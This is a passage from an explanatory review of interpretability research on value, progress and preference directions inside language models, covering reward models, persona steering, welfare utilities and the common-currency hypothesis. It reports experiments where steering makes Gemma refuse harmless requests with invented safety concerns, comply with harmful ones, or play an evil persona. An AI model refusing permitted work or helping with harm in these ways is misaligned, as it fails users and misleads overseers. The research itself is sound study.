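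Further training on solved short maths problems or science questions also raised the model's projections for unseen correct answers from the same set, but not for correct answers from a harder maths benchmark. The model may have become more confident in those subjects. Training would also have made answers in a familiar format easier to predict, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

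### Confidence and desirability

In another experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a different word, such as "accordion" or "grapefruit". They used direct preference optimisation on lists of four or five items, always marking that copy's word as the better response. After training, the copies picked their word 88 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. The researchers then placed each item from a list in the model's reply, one at a time, and measured its projection on the value axis. The preferred word had the highest projection in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent.

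The training never mentioned the axis, so the rise suggests that learning a preference changes what the model treats as going well. The rise also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the preferred word, where it was about 25 times the rise for control words. When prompted to use its preferred word in variable names, a model wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as it did when steered towards high value.

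A word's projection on the axis is at best a weak guide to whether the models choose it. The models chose their preferred word in 88 percent of trials, but it had the highest projection in only about a third. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues give more direct evidence that the axis doesn't represent how desirable a word is. The preferred word's projection didn't rise when the word appeared in the user's list, before the model had chosen anything, and steering the word's activation in the list towards high value didn't make the model pick it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not the appeal of the options.

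The same games yielded a second direction that behaves more like desirability. The researchers found this "boundary axis" by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule with the next one, written after the first +1. For ten of the trained copies, they recorded how often each axis ranked the preferred word first. They ran the steering test on the original model, using ten words.

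| Test | Value axis | Boundary axis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred word ranked first in the reply, before and after training | 24.1% to 35.9% | Rises |
| Preferred word ranked first in the user's list, before and after training | 19.3% to 20.2% | Rises |
| Choice of a word when steering raises its projection in the list | No increase | 37.7% to 44.1% |

An increase of 6.4 percentage points is small, but pushing along the value axis, a useful control, had no such effect. Jiang and colleagues interpret the boundary axis as a general notion of how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to win the user's approval. If they are right, Qwen3-8B represents how well its own attempt is going separately from how good an option is, whereas the general hypothesis requires one direction to represent both.

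### Winning without pleasure

Progress also differs from valence. Williams gives the example of a cool-headed chess player who keeps track of how well the game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. Progress and valence can even move in opposite directions, since people often become more anxious as they get closer to something they want. A pleasant smell or a sudden pain can also have strong valence without changing how close someone is to a goal.

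The maze and the hidden-rule game both vary success, so neither can show whether an axis tracks pleasant events. People usually write cheerfully about success and complain about failure, so a model could easily learn to connect success with positive language and failure with negative language. This may be why the Mold vector makes a model's answers more negative, even though the welfare axis aligns only weakly with the valence of emotions. A better test would vary progress and pleasantness independently. For example, a model could correctly calculate how many people died in a flood, or make a mistake while calculating how many cakes a party needs. The flood calculation should score higher than the cake calculation on a progress axis but lower on a valence axis.

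*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* (2026) describes a risk of using the welfare axis to reduce a model's reactions to failure, such as excessive doubt or refusing harmless requests. The axis combines these reactions with the model's record of whether it is succeeding. Raising the model's projection on the axis whenever it was failing would reduce doubt and refusals, but it might do so by making the model treat failure as success. The paper proposes checking separately whether the model can still detect its own mistakes.

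### Reward models and single words

Developers also build evaluation into some models deliberately. A reward model is a language model that they have modified to give each response a score. They train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88 percent chance of being preferred. Other models then train to produce responses with high scores. The score is typically a weighted sum of the last layer's activation, like the output of a linear probe, so a reward model usually has an evaluative direction by design. What that direction rewards is an empirical question.

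In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. Words that people rate as positive generally scored higher than negative ones. In eight of the ten models, the scores also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones.

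When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words now scored higher than positive ones, because they were better answers. The scores therefore measure how well a word answers the question, rather than how good the thing it names is. The scores for the two questions were not exact opposites either. Most tokens scored low on both, while "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (a recent word for the realisation that strangers have lives as rich as one's own) scored high on both. In one Llama-based model, fragments of computer code had some of the lowest scores for "greatest thing", although they are only useless as answers and don't name anything bad.

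Other influences had little to do with value. More common words tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, this held in eight of the ten models for "worst" and in five for "greatest". Some models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in responses that raters rejected as harmful, and that the models learned to penalise the words themselves. A single score can combine sentiment, relevance, familiarity and prejudice, and we can't tell from the score alone which of these produced it.

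### Preferences that predate the reward

Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured different answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model favoured variations of "love", and the Llama-based one favoured variations of "freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern, using 54 versions of the question and a psychological word list. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", and the Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

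The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama models assigned to these words, before anyone turned them into reward models. Those probabilities can themselves be read as rewards. In theory, training a model on a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Apart from scale and a constant, the reward that would turn one model into another is therefore

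reward = log (probability in the new model / probability in the old model)

The researchers used a version of this formula that gives little weight to words neither model is likely to produce. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, "Freedom" gets the highest reward for "greatest thing" and "Love" gets the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models they compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

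They then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. More data narrowed it further, and about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of it. The same amount didn't close the gap between either of these models and one based on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. A gap also remained between two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

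Like the maze study, these results indicate that training on rewards builds on evaluations a model has already learned from text. They also suggest that those evaluations vary between model families, so an axis found in Qwen may rank love and freedom differently from one found in Llama. The researchers measured scores and probabilities, not directions in the activations, and did not establish how a reward model inherits its preferences internally.

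## Preferences between tasks and experiences

When offered two tasks, a chat model chooses between them fairly consistently, even though it has no built-in score for tasks. Gilg and colleagues looked for the direction behind these choices, which they call the preference vector. Williams considers their results the strongest evidence so far for something like a common currency in a language model, because the vector puts different kinds of options on one scale and affects which one the model picks.

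### Evaluative and descriptive representations

How good an ice cream is, unlike how cold it is, depends on who is eating it. Similarly, an evaluative direction should respond differently to the same thing when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues call a direction evaluative if it predicts what the model prefers, responds differently to a task when the model's preference for that task changes, and changes what the model chooses when used for steering.

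The second condition is the most useful for ruling out descriptive directions. Because assistants avoid harmful tasks, a direction for harmfulness would predict many of their choices, and steering along it might well change those choices. The direction would fail only when the model began to prefer harmful tasks.

### Predicting choices between tasks

The 6,000 tasks came from five sources: real conversations with ChatGPT, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that set two values against each other. Gilg and colleagues used the Thurstonian model to estimate a utility for each task from the language model's choices between pairs. The default assistant's favourites included a comic story set in the world of a television series. Requests for help with bribery and false health claims ranked last.

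The probe learned to predict these utilities from prompts that contained only one task, so it couldn't read off a choice the model had already made. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a topic such as coding or fiction out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

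A probe could do quite well by recognising topics, because harmful requests rank low and stories rank high. The researchers therefore compared their probes with one trained on a text encoder's output, which reflects only the content of a task. The probes on the chat models did better than this baseline, and their lead was larger on topics absent from training. The chat models have 27 and 122 billion parameters and the encoder has 8 billion, so some of the lead may come from representing the task's content better rather than from evaluating the task.

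### Changing the preference but not the task

To test the second condition, Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured how much the model's choices and the probe's scores changed. For tasks about the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was 0.88 when the prompt gave the model opposing attitudes to parts of the same task, for example by saying it loves cheese but finds maths tedious when the task was a maths problem about cheese. Such a prompt doesn't specify which attitude should take priority, so the probe's scores seem to reflect how the model resolves the conflict.

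In a subtler version, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed. It said the person was either fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions of the biography mention the topic, so a direction that only marked topics named in the prompt could not distinguish them. But the probe could be detecting the model's inference about which task the person would like, rather than a preference of the model's own.

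The researchers' main test used a persona prompt for a character who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, wrote a reply fulfilling each request, and read the probe at the end of each reply. The figures below are for Gemma and show the average score for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
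|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Trained on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful replies higher, but the text encoder's probe did not. The researchers conclude that the preference vector represents what the current character favours, not a fixed property of the text.

The contrast is less sharp than the change of sign suggests. The encoder's gap shrank by 69 percent, so much of the shift could be recovered from the text alone. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. The gap narrowed without reversing at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. If the evil persona represents harmful tasks as good, the reversal should already appear when the model reads the request, where the instruction to lie did reverse Gemma's scores for true and false statements.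 The score at the end of a reply may instead partly reflect how well the reply suits the character. Helping with a crime is out of character for the assistant but not for the evil persona.

### From a value to a choice

In the main steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. This moved Gemma's choices from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, using a vector only 6 percent of the usual length of an activation. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers could also steer just one of the two tasks. When both were harmless, subtracting the vector from one task was enough to stop Gemma from choosing it, but adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because most harmless tasks already have a high value.

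The studies of goal progress reported no separate value for each option. In Gemma, changing the activations on one task's tokens changes the model's preference between that task and the other, as expected if the model assigns a value to each option and then compares them.

Another experiment suggests when Gemma compares the tasks. The researchers showed it the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. Copying it at every layer reversed 56.9 percent of choices. Copying it at a single layer worked best between layers 28 and 34, and had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onwards. Steering the tasks' own tokens works mainly between layers 17 and 26. So Gemma may first evaluate the tasks, then store its choice at the end of the message, and finally use that choice to begin its answer.

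The copied activation partly encodes which position to choose, such as the second, regardless of which task is there. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the activation still reversed about 31 percent of choices, compared with about 84 percent when the tasks were the same.

Removing the preference vector left 98 to 99 percent of Gemma's choices unchanged, which limits the claim. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75 and 96 percent the same. The random directions had the same length as the preference vector, but the researchers didn't match how much of the activation each removal took away, so the comparison doesn't establish that the vector matters less than a random direction. It does make it harder to argue that removing any single direction is too small a change to affect the model's choices.

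The vector is also not unique, since probes at right angles to it work almost as well on familiar kinds of task. The first of these probes also tracked the preferences of other personas nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the original. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that a direction with these properties exists.

The probe predicts utilities better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but steering barely shifts Qwen's choices. Increasing the steering strength from 10 to 200 percent of the usual length of an activation didn't consistently increase the effect, which stayed between 5 and 17 percentage points.

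### One direction in many characters

Gilg and colleagues next asked whether different characters share the direction. They prompted Gemma to play a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They measured each character's preferences and applied the probe trained on the default assistant.

If the probe only predicted what the assistant would like, it could do no better on another character than the correlation between the assistant's utilities and that character's. For the evil persona, that correlation was −0.146, but the probe's predictions correlated with the persona's utilities at +0.243. The probe also beat this baseline in every other pairing of training and test characters.

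The probes transfer between characters, but far from completely. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. In pairings that left out the default assistant, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the utilities of the character it was applied to and at 0.674 with those of the character it was trained on. The predictions therefore still reflect much of the training character's preferences. Training on a mixture of four characters, with the total kept at 2,000 tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, so some of this bias comes from fitting the probe to a single character.

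Probes trained on different characters had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, which looks like strong evidence for separate directions. It is weaker than it looks, because two probes can give similar scores even if they are at right angles. Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 100 and 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but the correlation between their scores is

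(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98

because almost all of the variation is in the first entry, which both probes weight equally. Steering is a better guide to whether the characters share a mechanism. The assistant's preference vector moved the choices of all six other characters, from about 5 percent to about 95 percent on average.

The researchers could make the evil persona choose a harmless task by steering that task's tokens upwards. If the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, steering should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task, whichever task's tokens they steered. In open-ended conversation, though, the vector did strengthen the current character. On questions that gave the model nothing to refuse, it raised a judge's rating of the evil persona's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, but left the default assistant's rating at the bottom of the scale. The vector's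 effect therefore depends on the character, which fits an evaluative direction better than one for cruel content.

Probes transferred inconsistently to characters created by fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the baseline did. In Qwen-3.5-122B, probes did not transfer between the assistant and a version fine-tuned into a sadist, which chose the harmful task 78 percent of the time. Each version's own probe correlated with its preferences, at 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the assistant's preferences at +0.05.

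The seven-character comparison used Gemma and the sadist experiment used Qwen, so their results may differ because of the model. They therefore don't establish that prompts reuse a model's existing scale while deeper changes to character can install a new one. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to represent its characters' preferences with a shared set of directions, while a larger one can represent them separately. If that is right, a general axis would be harder to find in the most capable models.

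### Comparing past conversations

People sometimes choose tasks they don't enjoy, so a preference about what to do next can differ from an evaluation of how something went. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues studied the second kind of judgment by putting the transcripts of two conversations into a model's context, as if the model had taken part in both, and asking which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". According to Williams, the team collected such comparisons of conversations, images and audio clips from 56 models and fitted utilities to the answers.

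The fitted utilities described the answers of larger models better than those of smaller models. The researchers also asked for a happiness rating from 1 to 7 after a single conversation. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities from the comparisons, which means that one set of answers accounts for about 22 percent of the variance in the other (0.47² = 0.22). That is modest for two questions that both ask about happiness, but a seven-point scale is coarse, and agreement was closer in more capable models.

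Choices alone leave the zero of a utility scale undefined, but the researchers estimated a point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The Center for AI Safety lists scores relative to this point, including these:

| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Writing good news | +1.09 |
| Providing therapy | +0.75 |
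| Writing bad news | −0.12 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User makes violent threats | −1.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User tries to make the model break its rules | −1.63 |

Writing good news and writing bad news are similar tasks, but their scores differ by 1.21, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the content of the conversation. Unpleasant content can't fully explain the scores, because people in therapy also describe their troubles, and those conversations score about two points higher than ones with a user in crisis. Threats against the model and crises in the user's life score almost the same but differ greatly along the pain direction, so that direction alone probably doesn't produce the happiness judgments.

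The researchers also trained probes on twelve open models to predict the utilities from the activation at the last token of a conversation, before any question about happiness. The probes correctly predicted 82.9 percent of the comparisons, against 84.6 percent for utilities fitted directly to the answers. Guessing would get 50 percent, so the probes achieved about 95 percent of the fitted utilities' improvement over chance. The information is therefore present before the question is asked, but it could be a description of the conversation that the model later uses to work out an answer.

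To test whether the evaluations affect behaviour, the researchers told models they could end a conversation at any point by calling a function. Models were more likely to end low-utility conversations, though Williams notes that the relationship was much stronger in some models than others. He also suggests a simpler explanation. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both leave those conversations and report that they made it sad, without one causing the other.

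Steering could separate these explanations. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction made a model leave an ordinary conversation, that would be some evidence that the direction drives the behaviour. Williams points out that the researchers didn't run this test. They also gave the models no way to prolong or repeat a good conversation, so their results link only the bad end of the scale to action.

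The Center for AI Safety did try to manipulate the evaluations from outside, by optimising inputs until models preferred them as strongly as possible. Although the training used only forced choices, these inputs also raised happiness ratings and made the models' replies more positive. The Center presents this as evidence that the three measures share an underlying quantity. But the optimised text is a list of pleasant things, such as sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread, and would score highly on any measure of tone. The optimised images look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, smiling faces and lush gardens. A representation of pleasant content would therefore be enough to make choices, happiness ratings and the tone of replies move together.

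### Points against pain

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) combined choices, probes and interventions in a much simpler setting. They used a game that Geoff Keeling and colleagues devised in 2024, in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In some versions picking 3 also brings pain, and in others picking 2 also brings pleasure. The prompt describes how intense the pain or pleasure is, either with a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" or "excruciating".

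| Version | Valid answers | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain for choosing 3, in numbers | 498 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 399 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in numbers | 497 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 400 | 1 | 397 |

Gemma-2-9B gave up a point to avoid pain at almost every intensity, including 1 out of 10. It also gave up a point for pleasure described in numbers, but almost never for pleasure described in words. If a model weighed points and feelings on a common scale, it should accept slight pain for a point and refuse severe pain, and its choices should depend little on how the prompt expresses the intensity. Gemma's choices look more like the result of a few learned rules, though testing a wider range of points might reveal a trade-off that a one-point test can't.

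Probes inside the model distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts with an AUC of 1.00 from the first layers onwards, compared with 0.741 for a baseline that only counted words. This result adds very little, because the prompts contain the word "pain" or the word "pleasure". Counting one word should therefore separate them perfectly, and a baseline that fails to do so is not a fair comparison. Bianco and Shiller also scored the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them. The templates produce only 36 different prompts with pain or pleasure, and a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of so few points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

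The interventions are more informative. The researchers steered along the difference between the average pleasure and average pain activations, at the last token in layer 15 of 42, and measured

margin = log (P(2) / P(3))

The margin between the output scores for "2" and "3" began at 1.25, which corresponds to a 78 percent chance of choosing "2" over "3". The strongest push towards pleasure raised this chance to 90 percent, and the strongest push towards pain lowered it to 42 percent. Small pushes had no measurable effect. As a check, the strongest pushes were repeated along a direction built to raise the score for "2" relative to "3". These moved the margin by 50 to 59, compared with 0.94 to 1.56 for the pleasure–pain direction. Removing the pleasure–pain direction lowered the margin by only 0.125.

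The design makes the weak effect hard to interpret. Pleasure attached to 2 and pain attached to 3 are both reasons to pick 2, so turning an internal "pain" signal into a "pleasure" signal needn't change the answer. The push also applied to the last token of the prompt rather than to the description of one option, so it couldn't make one option look better than the other the way steering a task's own tokens does. At layer 13, the same kind of push had the opposite effect. The results therefore give little support for a common currency in Gemma-2-9B, without being strong evidence against one.

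### Attaching value to a meaningless label

The wording of a task, conversation or description of pain could explain a model's preference for or against it. The zone experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* avoids this problem because the zone names are meaningless and, in the strictest version, the text is the same in every condition. The experiment's valence direction comes from 448 passages about four pleasant and four unpleasant states.

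The main measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the steered zone's probability to the other zone's. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised this from 1.78 to 3.53. The model would have named the same zone without steering, but steering raised that zone's probability from 86 to 97 percent and multiplied the odds in its favour by 5.75 (e^1.75).

Steering could also make a zone more noticeable without making it seem better, so the researchers also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If the zone were only more noticeable, the model should choose it more often in answer to both questions, but the effect reversed on the second question. On a measure that combines the two questions, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models, including the two in which the original question had shown no robust effect. Directions for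 indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow had smaller effects than the valence direction in the five models with a clear result.

The effect doesn't require a description of the zone. When each visit consisted only of the zone's name and an empty reply, the valence direction still outperformed all the random directions in every model except Gemma-3-27B. Five of the seven models could reproduce the passages about as accurately after strong steering as without it, so steering doesn't seem to work by garbling the model's memory of what it read.

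In the three models tested, steering another person's visits moved the model's own choice 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much as steering the model's own visits. When both visitors were in the same conversation, the other person's visits affected the model's choice slightly less, 80 to 88 percent as much as its own visits did. Predictions of the other person's choice also depended more on that person's visits. The models can therefore take some account of whose experience it was.

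The valence direction hardly changed while OLMo-2-32B learned to base choices on it. Directions computed at four stages of training had cosine similarities above 0.995 with each other, so preference training seems to have connected an existing direction to the model's choices instead of creating a new one.

The evidence that the model acts to change its own state is less clear. When given a tool for removing steering, OLMo-2-32B removed positive steering on only 4 to 5 percent of turns, far less often than it removed negative steering. However, the model had to write about how things were going while the steering was on, so it could have been reacting to its own gloomy text. No version of the experiment held the text fixed to rule this out.

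Gemma-3-27B is one of the two models in which valence steering had no robust effect on the question of where to continue, even though the preference vector controls its choices between tasks almost completely. Steering strength can't explain this, because the valence steering went up to 15 percent of the typical length of an activation and the preference steering needed only 6 percent. The layer might explain it, because the valence experiment steered every model at its middle layer, which is layer 31 in Gemma, while the preference vector has most of its effect between layers 17 and 26. Alternatively, Gemma may use different directions for pleasant states and preferred tasks. Steering with both directions at layer 23, on both kinds of choice, would distinguish these explanations.

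## One axis or several

Researchers have found directions inside language models for sentiment, the valence of emotions, agreement, progress towards a goal and preference. The case for treating them all as one axis has four steps:

1. Each of these properties has a direction.
2. The directions correlate with one another.
3. Steering along one of them changes judgments about the others.
4. Therefore they are all the same direction.

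Other researchers have made parts of this argument. Lu and colleagues describe a "near-perfect alignment" between their judgment axis and the axes for valence and truth, and infer that all three share a computational core. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the directions others have found for confidence and correctness could be components of a more general value direction.

### A direction for each property

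The evidence for the first step is good, but it shows only that a usable direction exists. One of Gilg and colleagues' refitted preference probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.705 with the original, even though the two probes' underlying utilities correlated at 0.931. In *The Pain Axis*, two versions of the pain direction have an average cosine similarity of 0.61.

Two attempts to measure the same property can give directions with a cosine of 0.6 or 0.7. Directions for preference and emotional valence therefore don't need a cosine near 1 to count as one axis, though 0.1 would still be far too low.

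### Correlated projections and aligned directions

The second step is ambiguous. Two directions "correlate" if they give similar scores to the same texts, but also if they point the same way, and neither implies the other. For directions v and w, the correlation between projections is

r = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of entries in the activations varies together across a set of texts. Without the Σs, this is the formula for the cosine. The two numbers are equal if all the entries vary equally and independently, which they don't in a real model.

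Suppose that an invented model has two entries, one for how pleasant the wording is and one for how well things turn out. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. In ordinary writing, good news mostly comes in pleasant words. If each entry has a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3.8, then

r = 3.8 / √(4 × 4) = 0.95

Adding cheerful announcements of redundancies and grim reports of successful rescues to the same model's inputs lets wording and outcome vary independently. The covariance and correlation between the two projections then fall to 0, though nothing inside the model has changed. Steering would also have revealed the difference, because a push along the first direction leaves the second projection unchanged.

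Two directions can also have a high cosine similarity even though projections onto them are only weakly correlated. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. If the two entries of the activation vectors are uncorrelated and the second has 100 times the variance of the first, the projections correlate at only 0.13.

The "near-perfect alignment" that Lu and colleagues report is a correlation between projections, and the directions themselves are much less similar. The choice of texts also affects the correlation, because pooling texts on different subjects can hide a relationship or create one, as with Darnell's profits and losses.

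Cosines also have a weakness, because they depend on which examples the researcher contrasts. *VIAS* (2026), which presents a method for steering models to follow an organisation's values, compares directions for 21 values. When built the simple way, the directions had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models. This is weak evidence for a single axis, because each pair of examples contrasted a response that followed all the relevant values with one that violated all of them. The directions mostly captured compliance in general, and each had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.99 with an overall comply-or-violate direction. The pain direction's similarity to negative emotion also depended on the comparison sentences.

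### Reading a cosine of 0.12

Williams reports that the maze study by Han and colleagues directly compared reward with emotion. The axis from Mold to Gold has a cosine of 0.12 with the valence component of emotion vectors, with Gold on the pleasant side and Mold on the unpleasant side.

The main model in that study, Qwen3-4B, has activations with 2,560 entries. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2560), so a cosine of 0.12 is about six times the size expected by chance. The overlap is still small, because the two directions share only 1.4 percent of their squared length (0.12² = 0.0144).

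The cosine expected by chance is hard to define because real activations don't spread evenly through the space. If almost all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, a typical random cosine would be 0.1, so a cosine of 0.12 would be unremarkable. A control from the study helps, because vectors from the same model before maze training did not fall on opposite sides of the valence component.

Even a cosine of 0.12 could be enough to sort emotions almost perfectly by valence. Suppose that a typical emotion vector of length 1 has a valence part of 0.52, as in Claude, and that the rest of the reward axis has nothing to do with emotions. The valence part contributes 0.12 × 0.52 = 0.062 to the vector's projection on the reward axis. The remainder of the vector, with length 0.85, meets the axis at a nearly random angle and contributes about 0.85 / √2,560 = 0.017. The emotions' projections on the two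 axes would correlate at

0.062 / √(0.062² + 0.017²) = 0.96

Moving an activation by 1 along the reward axis would move it only 0.12 along the valence component, even though a plot of these projections would look like strong evidence for one axis. So if steering towards Mold makes a model's answers gloomier, much of that effect may come from movement in directions other than the valence component.

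### Moral, grammatical and economic value

To find out whether a correlation comes from the texts or the model, researchers have to separate kinds of good that normally occur together. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya did this for morality and grammar in *Value Entanglement* (2026). They described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, and wrote each description in four versions with increasing numbers of errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and for grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

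Many open models mixed morality with grammar when rating sentences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two ratings correlated at 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water projects. Projections on the model's internal directions for morality and grammar correlated at up to 0.75. The ratings still correlated at 0.40 among sentences matched for predictability, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because ungrammatical and immoral sentences are both unusual.

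This is better evidence for a shared component than a correlation on ordinary text, because the design removed the connection between morality and grammar from the sentences. But morality affected the projections for grammar, while grammar had no significant effect on the projections for morality. If both were on a single axis, each should have affected the other.

A small overlap can produce this pattern. Suppose that the grammar direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the morality direction, and that the sentences differ 5.5 times as much in morality as in grammar. The projections then correlate at

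(0.2 × 5.5) / √((0.2 × 5.5)² + 0.98²) = 0.75

The moral content swamps the grammar score, while the morality score contains no grammar at all. (The factor of 5.5 is chosen to match the result, but the set does include some extreme acts.)

Cho and colleagues then intervened on the morality direction. Removing it had unreliable effects, so they instead reversed each activation's position along it, which corrected the confusion. If both judgments lay on one axis, the reversal should have made good grammar look bad.

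They also added watches and other objects of different prices to the scenes. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and at only 0.24 with the actual prices. This result is weaker, because the prompt asked for the economic value of the whole sentence, and a sentence about saving a life arguably describes something worth more than a watch.

How much the models mixed different kinds of good varied by model family and had almost no relation to size. The closed models in the study didn't mix morality with grammar, though some, including GPT-5.4 nano, mixed it with economic value. So at least some models can keep these kinds of good separate in their answers.

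### When steering one direction affects another judgment

Steering a model along the direction for one judgment can change a second judgment, even if the second has its own direction. A partial overlap between the directions is enough, as when moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also moved it towards "kind". Later layers may also use both directions to produce the same behaviour.

Two steering directions can both affect refusal without being the same axis, because a model could refuse for different reasons. It might expect to fail, dislike the task or judge the task harmful. Steering towards Mold makes models refuse more requests. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B down its preference vector, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify this. Steering it up raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, but Gemma also turned down some work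 at that end, apparently because it considered the work beneath it.

A more informative experiment would remove the overlap first:

v′ = v − (v · w / ‖w‖²) w

Steering along v′ leaves the projection on w unchanged at that layer. If it doesn't affect the judgment associated with w, the overlap was responsible for v's effect on that judgment. If the effect remains, the two directions influence the judgment separately. For the reward axis and emotional valence, v′ would keep 99.3 percent of v's length, so the small reduction in length couldn't explain a lost effect.

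Some directions already differ on ordinary prompts. When Jiang and colleagues projected 55,000 real prompts onto the progress axis in Qwen3-8B, the lowest scores went to questions about Taiwan's status and requests for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* and a paragraph about living in Austria. The highest went to routine tasks such as extracting a figure for fund purchases from a document. This ranking makes sense as a measure of confidence in completing a well-defined task but would be strange as a measure of pleasantness. These are only the extremes, so confidence and pleasantness could still be weakly related across all the prompts.

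### Why pairwise overlap isn't enough

The conclusion doesn't follow even if every property overlaps with some central direction. In Qwen2.5-14B, the opinion axis has a similarity of 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. Treated as cosines, these limit the cosine between valence and truth to the range

0.556 × 0.640 ± √(1 − 0.556²) × √(1 − 0.640²)

which runs from −0.28 to 0.99. Valence and truth could be nearly identical, unrelated or mildly opposed.

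The published directions also come from different models: emotional valence from Claude, preference from Gemma, reward from Qwen3-4B and progress from Qwen3-8B. Researchers cannot calculate a cosine between directions in different models' activation spaces, so similar behaviour is the only link between many of these findings.

### Common currency

The idea of a common currency comes from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. An animal may have to choose between resting, tending a wound and looking for food. Because these options differ in kind, it can't compare them by amount. Williams cites a 2012 review by Levy and Glimcher for the standard solution, which is to value them all on a single scale.

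Williams also uses the philosopher Chandra Sripada's distinction between a scale that summarises choices and one that produces them. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can assign utilities that describe them perfectly, whatever process led to the choices. But a common currency, in the sense used for the brain, has to be part of the process that produces the choices.

For example, suppose that a model follows three rules in order: avoid harmful tasks, then prefer creative ones, then prefer short ones. It has a yes-or-no feature for each property and no scale. Its choices still fit the utility

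U = −4 × harmful + 2 × creative + short

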